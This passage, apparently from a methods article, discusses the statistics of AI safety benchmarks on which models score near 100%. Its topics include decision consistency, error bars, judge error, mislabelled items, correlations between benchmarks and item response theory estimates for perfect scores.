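| 0.5% | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 2% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 0.96 |

The verdict is reliable for models far from the threshold but little better than a coin toss for a model right on it. Averaging across models hides this when nearly all of them pass comfortably. Suppose 76 of 80 models have a true failure rate of 0.5% and the other four have 2%. Decision consistency is 0.98, even though the test can't give a consistent verdict on any of the four models of concern.

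Much of that 0.98 is agreement by chance. If 98% of verdicts are passes, two unrelated sets of verdicts would agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, kappa is only 0.39. Wolkowitz and Smith give a milder case, in which 95 of 100 people get the same result on both attempts, chance alone would produce 86% agreement, and kappa is 0.64. They call this a paradox and see it as a reason not to use kappa for licensing exams. For a safety benchmark, the low value is a useful warning that the high agreement comes mostly from the easy cases. But kappa depends on how many models in the cohort pass, so it has the same weakness as reliability. A table like the one above is the clearest thing to publish, because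 it shows the weak spot and needs no cohort.

Samuel Livingston took another route in 1972. He kept the form of a reliability coefficient but measured distances from the threshold instead of the average:

(reliability × variance + (mean − threshold)²) / (variance + (mean − threshold)²)

For the 40 strong models above, with a reliability of 0.40 and a mean of 394, the coefficient is 0.58 if the threshold is 392 passes. Lowering the threshold to 380 raises the coefficient to 0.97. The test is no more precise, but it is easier to be sure that these models meet the lower threshold. According to the documentation for Lertap, a test-analysis program, the measurement specialist Ronald Berk preferred the plain proportion of consistent decisions to both this coefficient and kappa.

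Methods that need only one sitting have another problem when scores are near the ceiling. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias*, explain that Subkoviak offered two estimates of a test-taker's true score, either the observed average or that average pulled towards the group average. The first gives a model that passed all 400 items an estimated true failure rate of zero and a consistency of exactly 1, which is overconfident. The second avoids this but depends on the rest of the cohort's scores.

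The binomial distribution also assumes that a model has the same chance of passing every item. On the 100-item benchmark above, a model whose chance of passing each item equalled that item's pass rate would have a noise variance of 3.29, while the binomial formula gives 4.66. Wolkowitz and Smith report some agreement that these methods still work acceptably when the assumption is violated. They also warn that software for the widely used Livingston–Lewis method, which fits a smooth curve to the distribution of true scores, can fail to run if the threshold lies where nobody scored. This could happen with a threshold of 95% on a benchmark where every model scores above 97%.

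### Comparing two models

To decide whether one model is safer than another, the cohort is irrelevant. Suppose they pass 98% and 99% of the same 400 items, which means 8 failures and 4. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.98 × 0.02/400 + 0.99 × 0.01/400) = 0.0086

The gap of 0.01 is about 1.2 standard errors, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the true pass rates were 98% and 99%, the benchmark would need about 1,130 items for the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, and about 2,300 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

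These calculations assume that the 400 items are independent. If the benchmark consists of 100 requests in four wordings each, and a model that fails one wording always fails all four, there are effectively only 100 independent items. The standard error then doubles, and the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors.

#### Pairing by item

Because both models answered the same prompts, an analyst can compare them item by item. Items that both pass or both fail don't affect the gap, so only items that exactly one model fails count. If b items are failed by the first model alone and c by the second alone, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

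√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

If the two models have no failures in common, b is 8 and c is 4, and the gap is still about 1.2 standard errors. But if the better model's four failures are all among the other's eight, b is 4 and c is 0. The same scores then differ by 2.0 standard errors, which seems to meet the threshold for statistical significance.

Only four items separate the models, which is too few to show that either is safer. If the models were equally safe, each of those items would be equally likely to favor either one, and all four would favor the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The p-value from this exact calculation, called a sign test, cannot fall below the usual 0.05 unless at least six items separate the models. With six, seven or eight such items, all must favor the same model for the p-value to fall below 0.05, while nine allow one exception. When scores are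 near the ceiling, these items are worth counting before calculating anything else.

#### Why the usual error bars fail near 1

The 1.96 rule depends on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show how badly this approximation can work for small benchmarks. The formula gives a standard error of zero when a model passes every item, so the error bar disappears, and the bar can extend above 100% when the model passes almost every item.

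One study simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates and counted how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate. With 100 items, 92.5% of them did. This shortfall is modest, but the study drew true pass rates evenly from between 0 and 1. For a true pass rate of 99%, the same formula covers the true rate only about 63% of the time with 100 items, mainly because 37% of runs contain no failures. With 400 items, coverage is about 91%. Bootstrapping, which resamples the items with replacement, doesn't help, because resampling a run without failures only produces more runs without failures.

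Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, either of which takes a few lines of code. The Wilson interval pulls its centre slightly towards 50% and stays between 0 and 1:

| Result on 400 items | Usual 95% interval for the pass rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 failures (98%) | 96.6% to 99.4% | 96.1% to 99.0% |
| 4 failures (99%) | 98.0% to 99.98% | 97.5% to 99.6% |
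| 0 failures (100%) | 100% to 100% | 99.0% to 100% |

The Bayesian approach starts from an assumed distribution of pass rates and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform starting distribution, which treats every pass rate as equally likely beforehand. The approach has the practical advantage that it can give the probability that one model is better than another. If one model has 4 failures and the other has 8, and the results are treated as independent, the probability that the first is better is about 0.87. This is decent evidence for choosing between two otherwise similar models, but not enough to announce that one is safer.

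A uniform starting distribution makes a 30% pass rate as plausible as a 99% one, which is odd for a benchmark that almost every model passes. Bowyer and colleagues defend it because it lets the results determine the error bars, and they found that it usually did no worse than the normal approximation, even when the true rates were mostly high or mostly low. They also offer a paired version, which is better when item-level results are available.

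### Variation between repeated samples

Models answer with some randomness, so four failures out of 400 items can occur when every item has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, when four items always fail and the rest never do, or in cases between these extremes.

A single run can't distinguish these cases, but a second run can. In the first case, each of the four failed items has only a 1% chance of failing again, while in the second all four fail again. More generally, if a benchmark has n items and the analyst collects m answers to each, the variance of the average is

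(variance between items + variance within items / m) / n

With one answer per item, a 99% pass rate on 400 items has a standard error of 0.50 percentage points. Ten answers per item reduce the error to 0.16 points if all the variation is within items, but leave it at 0.50 if all the variation is between items. These figures assume the goal is to predict behaviour on similar prompts. If the goal is to measure behaviour on these exact 400 prompts, ten answers to each would always help.

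Repeated runs with the same settings also miss some sources of variation. Jo and Wilson argue that changes in wording, sampling settings and surrounding context shift a model's results systematically, which violates the assumption that errors are random. Benchmark authors usually word each request only one way, so a model that is sensitive to wording may get the same score in every run and a different one on a paraphrased version. Researchers who report error bars from repeated runs should therefore state what varied between the runs.

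### Judge error

When real failures are rare, even a good judge can be wrong about most of the responses it flags.

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are true failures, and that a judge catches 90% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of good responses. Out of 10,000 responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True passes | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
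| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 flags, or 31%, are correct. The model appears to fail 2.9% of the time, almost three times the true rate. A second model with a true failure rate of 2% would appear to fail 3.8% of the time, so it would seem to fail only 1.3 times as often as the first model when it actually fails twice as often.

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. The flag rate is the true failure rate times the catch rate, plus the true pass rate times the false-flag rate. Solving for the true failure rate gives

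true failure rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example it gives (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, as it should.

Near the ceiling, this correction is fragile because it subtracts two numbers of similar size. If the false-flag rate were really 1.5%, the true failure rate would be 1.6%, more than 50% higher. An estimate of 3% for the false-flag rate would make the corrected failure rate negative. Even with 500 human-checked good responses, the standard error on a 2% false-flag rate is about 0.6 percentage points. On a 400-item benchmark, chance variation in the number of flags alone gives the corrected failure rate a standard error of almost one percentage point.

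The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. Suppose two models both truly fail 1% of the time, but one explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its good responses compared with 1% of the other model's. Their scores will differ by about one point, the same as the gap between 98% and 99% above.

#### Reviewing every flagged failure

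A simpler remedy for a near-ceiling benchmark is to have people read every flagged response. In the example, 400 items produce about 12 flags, of which about four are real failures. A reviewer could check all the flags in an afternoon and remove most of the error. Human review takes little effort when flags are rare, so the case for it gets stronger as benchmarks approach saturation.

Reviewing only the flagged responses can only raise a model's score, because it leaves the 10% of failures that the judge missed. Looking for those among the passes is slow, since only about one unflagged response in 1,000 is a failure. It is more efficient to give the judge responses known to be harmful and see how many it catches.

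Human reviewers are fallible too. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One needed group training sessions and several rounds of annotation before mental health experts agreed well enough on what counted as harm. Another saw such disagreement as a real feature of safety rather than a fault to remove. Li and colleagues also cite the review of 210 safety benchmarks mentioned earlier, which found that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels, often by setting a minimum level of agreement and excluding borderline items. This filtering makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it probably also pushes scores towards the maximum, because cases that are obvious to people are likely to be easy for models too.

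### Finding mislabelled items

Sometimes a model fails an item because the item itself is faulty. If four of 400 items reward the wrong response, a model that behaves perfectly scores 99%, and a model can score 100% only by giving the wrong response on those four.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to search for mislabelled items among 20,986 from seven benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks ask a model to choose the best of several responses, so a pass means agreeing with the benchmark's choice. For each item, they used item response theory (IRT) to fit two curves relating the chance of passing to a model's overall ability. In the first, the chance approaches 1 as ability rises, as it should for a sound item. In the second, it falls towards 0, so the strongest models are the least likely to pass. An item's label is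 suspect if the second curve fits better.

Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or debatable, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, not counting debatable ones. A much simpler rule, counting how often the ten strongest models disagree with the label, reached 91.5%, so a benchmark team could get most of the benefit without fitting any curves. The method also needs a reasonably large set of models, since accuracy for the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

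Land and Bikel couldn't check every item by hand, so they used GPT-5.4 to weigh strong models' arguments for and against each label. These percentages therefore partly measure agreement among strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the cohort barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but other models may share its biases. Land and Bikel also found that strong models sometimes agree on a tempting wrong answer, so they treat a flag as a reason to review an item, not as proof of an error.

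The main problem with safety items is that they produce too few failures to analyse. Before fitting, Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, and a large share of these were safety items. In the easy safety part of the RM-Bench benchmark, the filters removed 359 of 1,050 items. Only 283 had results that correlated above 0.2 with the models' scores on the rest of that part. As with the correlation-based checks, one chance failure by a strong model can make a sound item look suspicious.

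Some of the safety errors they found are obvious to a human reader. One item asks, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", and the response labeled as preferred refuses to help. The method detected this error because enough models disagreed. If every model had accepted the refusal as correct, the item would have looked like a perfect result, and only someone reading the prompts could have found the mistake.

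## Why correlations between safety benchmarks are hard to interpret

If two safety benchmarks measure the same tendency, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Researchers correlate scores across a group of models to find out which benchmarks duplicate each other and which add something new. A low correlation may mean that two benchmarks measure different things, but noisy scores or a group of very similar models can also cause it, and both problems are common when models pass nearly every item. A high correlation can also be misleading, for instance when the same judge makes the same mistakes on both benchmarks.

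### How noise weakens a correlation

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of noise in 1904. Suppose each score is a true score plus an error, and the errors on one benchmark are unrelated to the true scores and to the errors on the other. The errors then add nothing to the covariance between the two sets of scores, but they increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so noise pulls it towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. Since reliability is the share of the variance that comes from true scores,

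observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and both benchmarks have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.25 = 0.4.

| Reliability of A | Reliability of B | Observed, if the true correlation is 0.8 | Observed, if the true correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
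| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

In the earlier example, the 40 strong models' scores on a 400-item benchmark had a reliability of 0.40. Two benchmarks with that reliability would correlate at only 0.40 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

The formula also implies that if two benchmarks have a high correlation and their errors are unrelated, both must be reliable in that cohort. Noise only shrinks a correlation towards zero, so a clearly negative correlation needs another explanation.

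### Restriction of range

A correlation also falls when the models in the cohort are too similar. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less so among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at r in a broad group of models, and an analyst keeps only a subset whose scores on one benchmark have u times the original standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the subset is

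u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

A correlation of 0.8 between two benchmarks drops to 0.55 when the choice of models halves the standard deviation of scores on one of them, and to 0.32 when it reduces the standard deviation to a quarter. A leaderboard limited to recent models from the large developers narrows the spread of scores in this way, because those developers all train their models to refuse the same sort of request.

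Adding weak models, by contrast, raises the correlation. Suppose scores on two 400-item benchmarks are unrelated among the 40 strong models. Adding the ten weak models from the earlier example, with true pass rates of 80% on both benchmarks, raises the Pearson correlation to about 0.98. It raises a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, to about 0.48. A strong model's score on one benchmark still gives no information about its score on the other.

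### When a correction makes things worse

Dividing the observed correlation between benchmarks A and B by √(reliability of A × reliability of B) should recover the true correlation, but the result depends heavily on the reliability estimates. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected value is 0.50 when both reliabilities are 0.6, 0.75 when both are 0.4, and 1.20, which is impossible for a correlation, when both are 0.25. When scores are near the ceiling, a handful of models can determine the reliability estimate, so an analyst may have no good way to choose between these figures.

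Correcting for unreliability also magnifies chance variation. With 53 independent models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.53. Dividing by 0.4 widens this to 0.08 to 1.32, so the true correlation could be almost any positive value. KR-20 underestimates reliability when a benchmark mixes several kinds of item, which makes the corrected correlation too high.

Correcting for restriction of range requires the standard deviation in a broader group, and there is no obvious broader group of language models to use. The correction also assumes a straight-line relationship, which fails near the ceiling, where scores have no room to rise. At a minimum, an analyst should take the reliabilities and the correlation from the same set of models. If a reliability is high because the set included ten weak models, it doesn't apply to a correlation among the other 40.

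### Weak agreement between benchmarks with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning. They grouped the benchmarks by their stated purpose, such as measuring refusal, over-refusal or bias. Then they ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings.

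To remove saturated benchmarks, they excluded any on which the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range. This removed CIVICS, the stereotype part of DecodingTrust, and two language-understanding tests, BoolQ and IMDB. They excluded four more because models' answers were often in the wrong format, which left 48. They had already stopped collecting data on several others that looked saturated, including BOLD, which Stanford AIMS Lab marks as unsaturated. HarmBench and XSTest, which Stanford AIMS Lab marks as saturated, passed the screen. Such disagreements are unsurprising because saturation depends on which models are tested and which rule is used.

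Unlike capability benchmarks, safety benchmarks with the same label did not agree consistently, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Correlations between benchmarks labelled refusal, safety detection or bias were often near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks item by item. For each pair, they hid 20% of the cells in the combined response matrix and fitted a simple IRT model to the rest, in which the chance of passing depends on the model's trait and the item's difficulty, each a single number. One version gave each model a single trait for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate trait for each benchmark. They scored predictions for the hidden cells by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted chance of passing than a randomly chosen failure.

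| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Capability, same label | 0.012 |
| Safety, same label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The last figure is hard to interpret because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, which moves their scores on the two kinds of benchmark in opposite directions. The average rank correlation between them is −0.42. In this statistical model, a shared trait can only move both scores in the same direction, so the model will fit badly even if a single tendency to refuse affects both. Desai and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability benchmarks by reversing the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores, but they don't describe doing the same for over-refusal.

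### Noise or different constructs?

Desai and colleagues don't report reliabilities, so their correlations alone can't show how much of the weak agreement is due to noise. Rough arithmetic suggests that noise explains only part of it. Their cohort is broad, with open models from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the saturation screen removed the benchmarks with the least spread at the top. Suppose a benchmark that barely passed the screen has an average score of 94% and true scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. Its reliability would be about 0.74 with 100 items and 0.92 with 400. If two such benchmarks, one of each length, had a true correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation would be about 0.66, well above the near-zero values they found.

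The item-level results also suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. When responses are mostly random, a separate trait for each benchmark should predict hidden cells no better than a shared trait, because each separate trait is estimated from less data. A gain from separate traits therefore suggests something consistent within each benchmark, which could be a different construct or a different way of scoring. Part of the gain may also come from the IRT model's assumption that the trait has the same spread on both benchmarks.

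One result fits the noise explanation better. When Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later, the gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 to 0.38. They reasonably conclude that old, weak models aren't responsible for the finding. But if newer models' safety scores are closer to the ceiling, lower reliability and a narrower range would also widen the gap.

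Desai and colleagues have released their item-level data, which could settle most of this without any new model runs. An analyst could split benchmarks A and B each into two random halves, keeping variants of the same request together. If A and B measure the same thing, half of A should correlate with half of B about as well as the halves of each benchmark correlate with each other, or more exactly, at the square root of the product of the two within-benchmark correlations. If the halves of A correlate at 0.9 and the halves of B at 0.8, but half of A correlates with half of B at only 0.3, noise isn't the reason A and B correlate weakly. If all three correlations are about 0.3, noise explains the weak correlation between A and B.

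Averaging over many random splits would remove the effect of chance in any one split. The analyst should compute error bars by resampling whole model families, because versions of the same model behave alike. Repeating the analysis on the stronger half of the cohort would show how much the agreement depends on weak models. This kind of split can't distinguish a difference in construct from a difference in scoring method, since a judge biased against one model's style will give that model lower scores in both halves.

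### The effect of the scoring method

Scoring and design seem to affect correlations between safety benchmarks a good deal. Desai and colleagues found that the race and gender versions of the same bias benchmark correlate far more strongly than two different benchmarks for bias against the same group, with average correlations differing by 0.72. If the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct traits, the opposite should be true.

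They also ran a regression on the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal to predict how strongly each pair correlates, based on whether the two benchmarks share a label and whether they share a scoring format. When they distinguished only between scoring by an LLM judge and all other scoring, the coefficient was 0.53 for a shared format and −0.06 for a shared label. When they also separated multiple-choice answers from free answers matched against a key, the coefficients were 0.28 for a shared format and 0.14 for a shared label.

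This is weaker evidence for a judge effect than it looks. In that set, every judge-scored benchmark tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks are judge-scored, so the effect of using a judge is hard to separate from the effect of testing refusal. Topic labels do badly in the regression partly because reasoning and comprehension benchmarks have different labels, even though capability benchmarks rank models similarly whatever their label. The one refusal benchmark not scored by a judge, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, is more informative because it behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks. But it is a single benchmark, and picking the safe option from a list is a different task from refusing a request.

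Replacing the default judge, Qwen3-30B, with Llama-3.3-70B on four benchmarks did not change the result, so the quirks of one judge do not explain it. But the replacement would not remove errors that both judges make. A cleaner test would score the same responses with several kinds of judge and check whether the correlations between benchmarks change.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers fewer benchmarks (eight, with 5,255 items in total) but many more models (192). The researchers fitted a separate IRT model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model a score on each of eight scales, and then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between the scales. The factor analysis used only the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

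One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' positions, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity model, classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String rules |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. If their errors are unrelated, Spearman's formula implies that each has a reliability of at least 0.79 in this cohort. A benchmark that Stanford AIMS Lab marks as saturated can evidently still separate models well when the cohort is broad enough. Some pairs of benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' data may likewise agree closely, even though the average agreement is low.

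Both benchmarks correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, with coefficients between −0.67 and −0.77. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that refuses readily scores well on the other two benchmarks and badly on this one. The correlations are too large to be noise, and in a plain average of the three scores, these opposing differences between models would partly cancel out.

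The other two factors are harder to interpret. AdvBench shares a factor with Health-ORSC, a benchmark of health questions, rather than with HarmBench, which also tests refusal of harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by string rules, and grouping all the benchmarks by kind of scoring gives the same three groups as the factors. Shared scoring errors could produce this pattern. If a string rule misclassifies the way some models phrase refusals, those models will lose marks on both benchmarks. Random noise could not produce it, because noise weakens a benchmark's correlation with all the others in the same proportion and creates no new factor. Scoring the AdvBench and Health-ORSC responses with an LLM judge would show whether the "contextual harm" factor reflects a tendency of the models or is a product of the rules.

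The researchers are unsure whether there are two factors or three. A standard measure of fit and one version of a test against random data supported three, while another version supported two. They also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the item responses. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, was best at two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models improved with a third dimension and slightly with a fourth. They treat "at least two" as the firm result. That seems right, since two of the three factors are based on only two benchmarks each.

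### Benchmarks that mix different kinds of prompt

A single benchmark can also contain prompts that measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) fits an IRT model in which each item can depend on several traits, without using any information about what each benchmark is supposed to measure. It recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning, from the results of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks.

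In WildJailbreak, a benchmark of attempts to trick models into complying, results on the harmful prompts were associated with safety and results on the benign ones with general reasoning. Only 250 of its 2,250 items are benign, so the total score still correlates strongly with safety (0.90 in absolute value). XSTest has a much more even mix of harmful and benign prompts, and its total score correlates about equally with safety and reasoning (0.53 and 0.46 in absolute value). HarmBench has a similar split, since its requests for copyrighted text are much less related to safety than its other items.

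Items that nearly every model passes make this problem worse, because they contribute almost nothing to the differences between models' total scores. Suppose a benchmark has 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. Across models, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point (two items) on the harmful half and 10 points (20 items) on the harmless half. If the halves are unrelated, the total correlates at 0.995 with the harmless half and at 0.10 with the harmful half. A correlation between this benchmark's total and another benchmark would therefore mostly reflect over-refusal, even though half the prompts are harmful.

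Saturation may also explain why ToxiGen, a toxic language test with an average score of 92%, correlates only weakly with either dimension. Ai2 gives the high scores as context for this result, but scores with low variance can still correlate strongly if the remaining differences are consistent. A reliability estimate for ToxiGen would help show whether they are.

BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, correlates at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Desai and colleagues similarly found that its accuracy score agrees more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, which showed that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a higher safety score may only mean that a model is more capable. Ai2's models all date from March 2025 or earlier, and the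 institute notes that a different set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

### Small cohorts

Many comparisons of safety benchmarks use far fewer models than these studies. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks. In one, R-Judge, a model must spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Another, AgentHarm, tests whether the model itself will carry out harmful tasks.

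With seven models, the share of safe records that a model correctly recognised as safe had a rank correlation of −0.64 with its AgentHarm safety score, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, about as many as chance alone would produce if the two benchmarks were unrelated. The estimate from 18 models is also uncertain, since leaving out a single organisation's models can change it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

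Wang and colleagues checked reliability by comparing scores on random halves of each test. After adjustment for the shorter length of a half, consistency was at least 0.96 for both benchmarks, so noise from the choice of items probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A more plausible explanation is that the benchmarks reward different things. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which can favour models that lack the skill to finish. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest of the 18 models, had the best AgentHarm score but recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

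In their data, a ceiling may also have hidden a relationship. In a separate test of harmful requests wrapped in a role-play jailbreak, 11 of 22 models refused every request. After adjusting for general knowledge, this test correlated at 0.50 with AgentHarm. Averaging over three jailbreaks left no model at the ceiling, and the correlation rose to 0.72. Removing a ceiling would be expected to raise the correlation, but adding two jailbreaks also changed what the test covers. With 19 models, the 95% interval around 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the rise could easily be chance.

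## What item response theory does with near-perfect scores

A raw score gives failures on all items equal weight. Item response theory (IRT) fits a curve to each item that shows how the chance of passing rises with an underlying ability. It then uses these curves to place each model on a common scale. On safety items, "ability" means a behavioural tendency, such as readiness to refuse harmful requests, rather than a skill. Some researchers claim that positions on this scale reveal differences between models whose raw scores are close to 100%.

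### The two-parameter model

A common choice for language models is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL. It gives the probability that a model with ability θ passes an item as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model passes an item half the time. The discrimination a sets how sharply the probability of passing rises around that point. If a is 1, a model has a 0.50 chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, 0.88 on an item two units easier and 0.98 on an item four units easier. If a is 2, the chances on the two easier items rise to 0.98 and 0.9997.

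Software estimates the item curves from the whole response matrix, then estimates each model's ability from that model's row. The 2PL assumes that one ability drives results on every item and that, once a model's ability is known, its result on one item doesn't help predict its result on another. Four wordings of the same request violate the second assumption, and IRT then overstates the precision of its estimates, just as the usual standard error does for a raw score.

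The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations. Analysts therefore fix the scale by convention, usually by assuming that abilities are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A distance of five units has meaning only under that convention.

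### Fisher information and easy items

Fisher information measures how much one item's result narrows the estimate of a model's ability. For the 2PL it is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. An item gives the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to choose items for each model, giving stronger models harder ones.

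| Discrimination | Item at the model's level | Item 2 units too easy | Item 4 units too easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.105 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.071 | 0.001 |

With a discrimination of 1, an item whose difficulty is four units below the model's ability gives 0.018 units of information, while an item matched to the model's ability gives 0.25. A benchmark of 400 of the easier items therefore measures the model's ability about as precisely as 28 matched items.

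Items with higher discrimination give even less information when they are far too easy. An item with a discrimination of 2 is four times as informative as an ordinary item at the model's own level, but four units below that level its information is only about 0.001, because the model has a 0.9997 chance of passing. All 400 such items would together give about half as much information as one well-placed item of the same kind. At that distance, the most informative discrimination is about 0.6, because a flatter curve leaves more chance of failure.

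Near the ceiling, P is close to 1, so an item's information is approximately a² times the chance of failing it. If every discrimination is 1, the total information is about equal to the expected number of failures. The 400 easy items in the example should produce about seven failures, so their total information is also about seven. The same shortage of failures that makes raw scores hard to compare also limits IRT.

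The 28 well-placed items are a substitute only when the goal is to locate a model on the scale. The model fails half of them, so they give no direct evidence about how often it fails plain requests. An analyst could estimate that failure rate from the fitted curves, but the estimate would depend on the curves having the right shape far from where the model was tested.

### Estimating ability from a perfect score

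The maximum likelihood estimate of a model's ability, θ, is the value that makes its observed passes and failures most probable. If the model passed every item, that probability is the product of its chances of passing each one. Every one of those chances rises with θ, so the product does too, and the estimate is infinite. *Post-hoc simulation study of computerized adaptive testing*, which concerns a medical licensing exam, describes the same problem for candidates who get every question right or every question wrong.

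Software can report a finite ability estimate when the maximum-likelihood estimate is actually infinite. According to RDocumentation, the testing package catR searches for abilities only between −4 and 4 by default, partly to avoid infinite estimates. A maximum-likelihood estimate of 4 for a perfect score would therefore be the edge of the search range, not a measurement of the model's ability.

A finite estimate needs an assumption from outside the row of answers. This is usually a prior, a distribution of abilities that the analyst assumes before seeing the answers. Combining the prior with the likelihood gives a posterior distribution. The posterior mode is the peak of this distribution, and the posterior mean is its average.

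Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, instead weighted the likelihood to remove the largest part of the bias in the ability estimate. Magis and Verhelst (2016), in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, proved that this method gives a finite estimate for any set of items and any pattern of answers.

To compare the methods, suppose a benchmark has 400 items, each with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of −4. Both posterior estimates in the table use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

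| Failures out of 400 | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mode | Posterior mean | Warm's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.99 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| 0 | Infinite | 1.55 | 1.66 | 2.69 |

The methods roughly agree when there are four failures but differ by more than one unit when there are none, even though the data are identical. Widening the prior's standard deviation to 2 moves the posterior mode for a perfect score from 1.55 to 2.47, and widening it to 3 moves the mode to 3.07. A perfect score provides no evidence about which width is right.

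The prior also makes the estimate look more precise. The standard error for the perfect score is 0.63 at the posterior mode and 1.4 with Warm's method. The standard error formula for the posterior mode adds the prior's information to that of the items, so with this prior the standard error can never exceed 1, even for a model that has answered no items.

When all the items are identical, Warm's method amounts to adding half a pass and half a failure to the record, so a perfect score counts as 400.5 passes out of 401. This too is an assumption. Magis and Raîche (2012), in *Random Generation of Response Patterns under Computerized Adaptive Testing*, point out that under the 2PL the result is the same as a posterior mode with Jeffreys' prior, which changes when items are added to the test or dropped from it.

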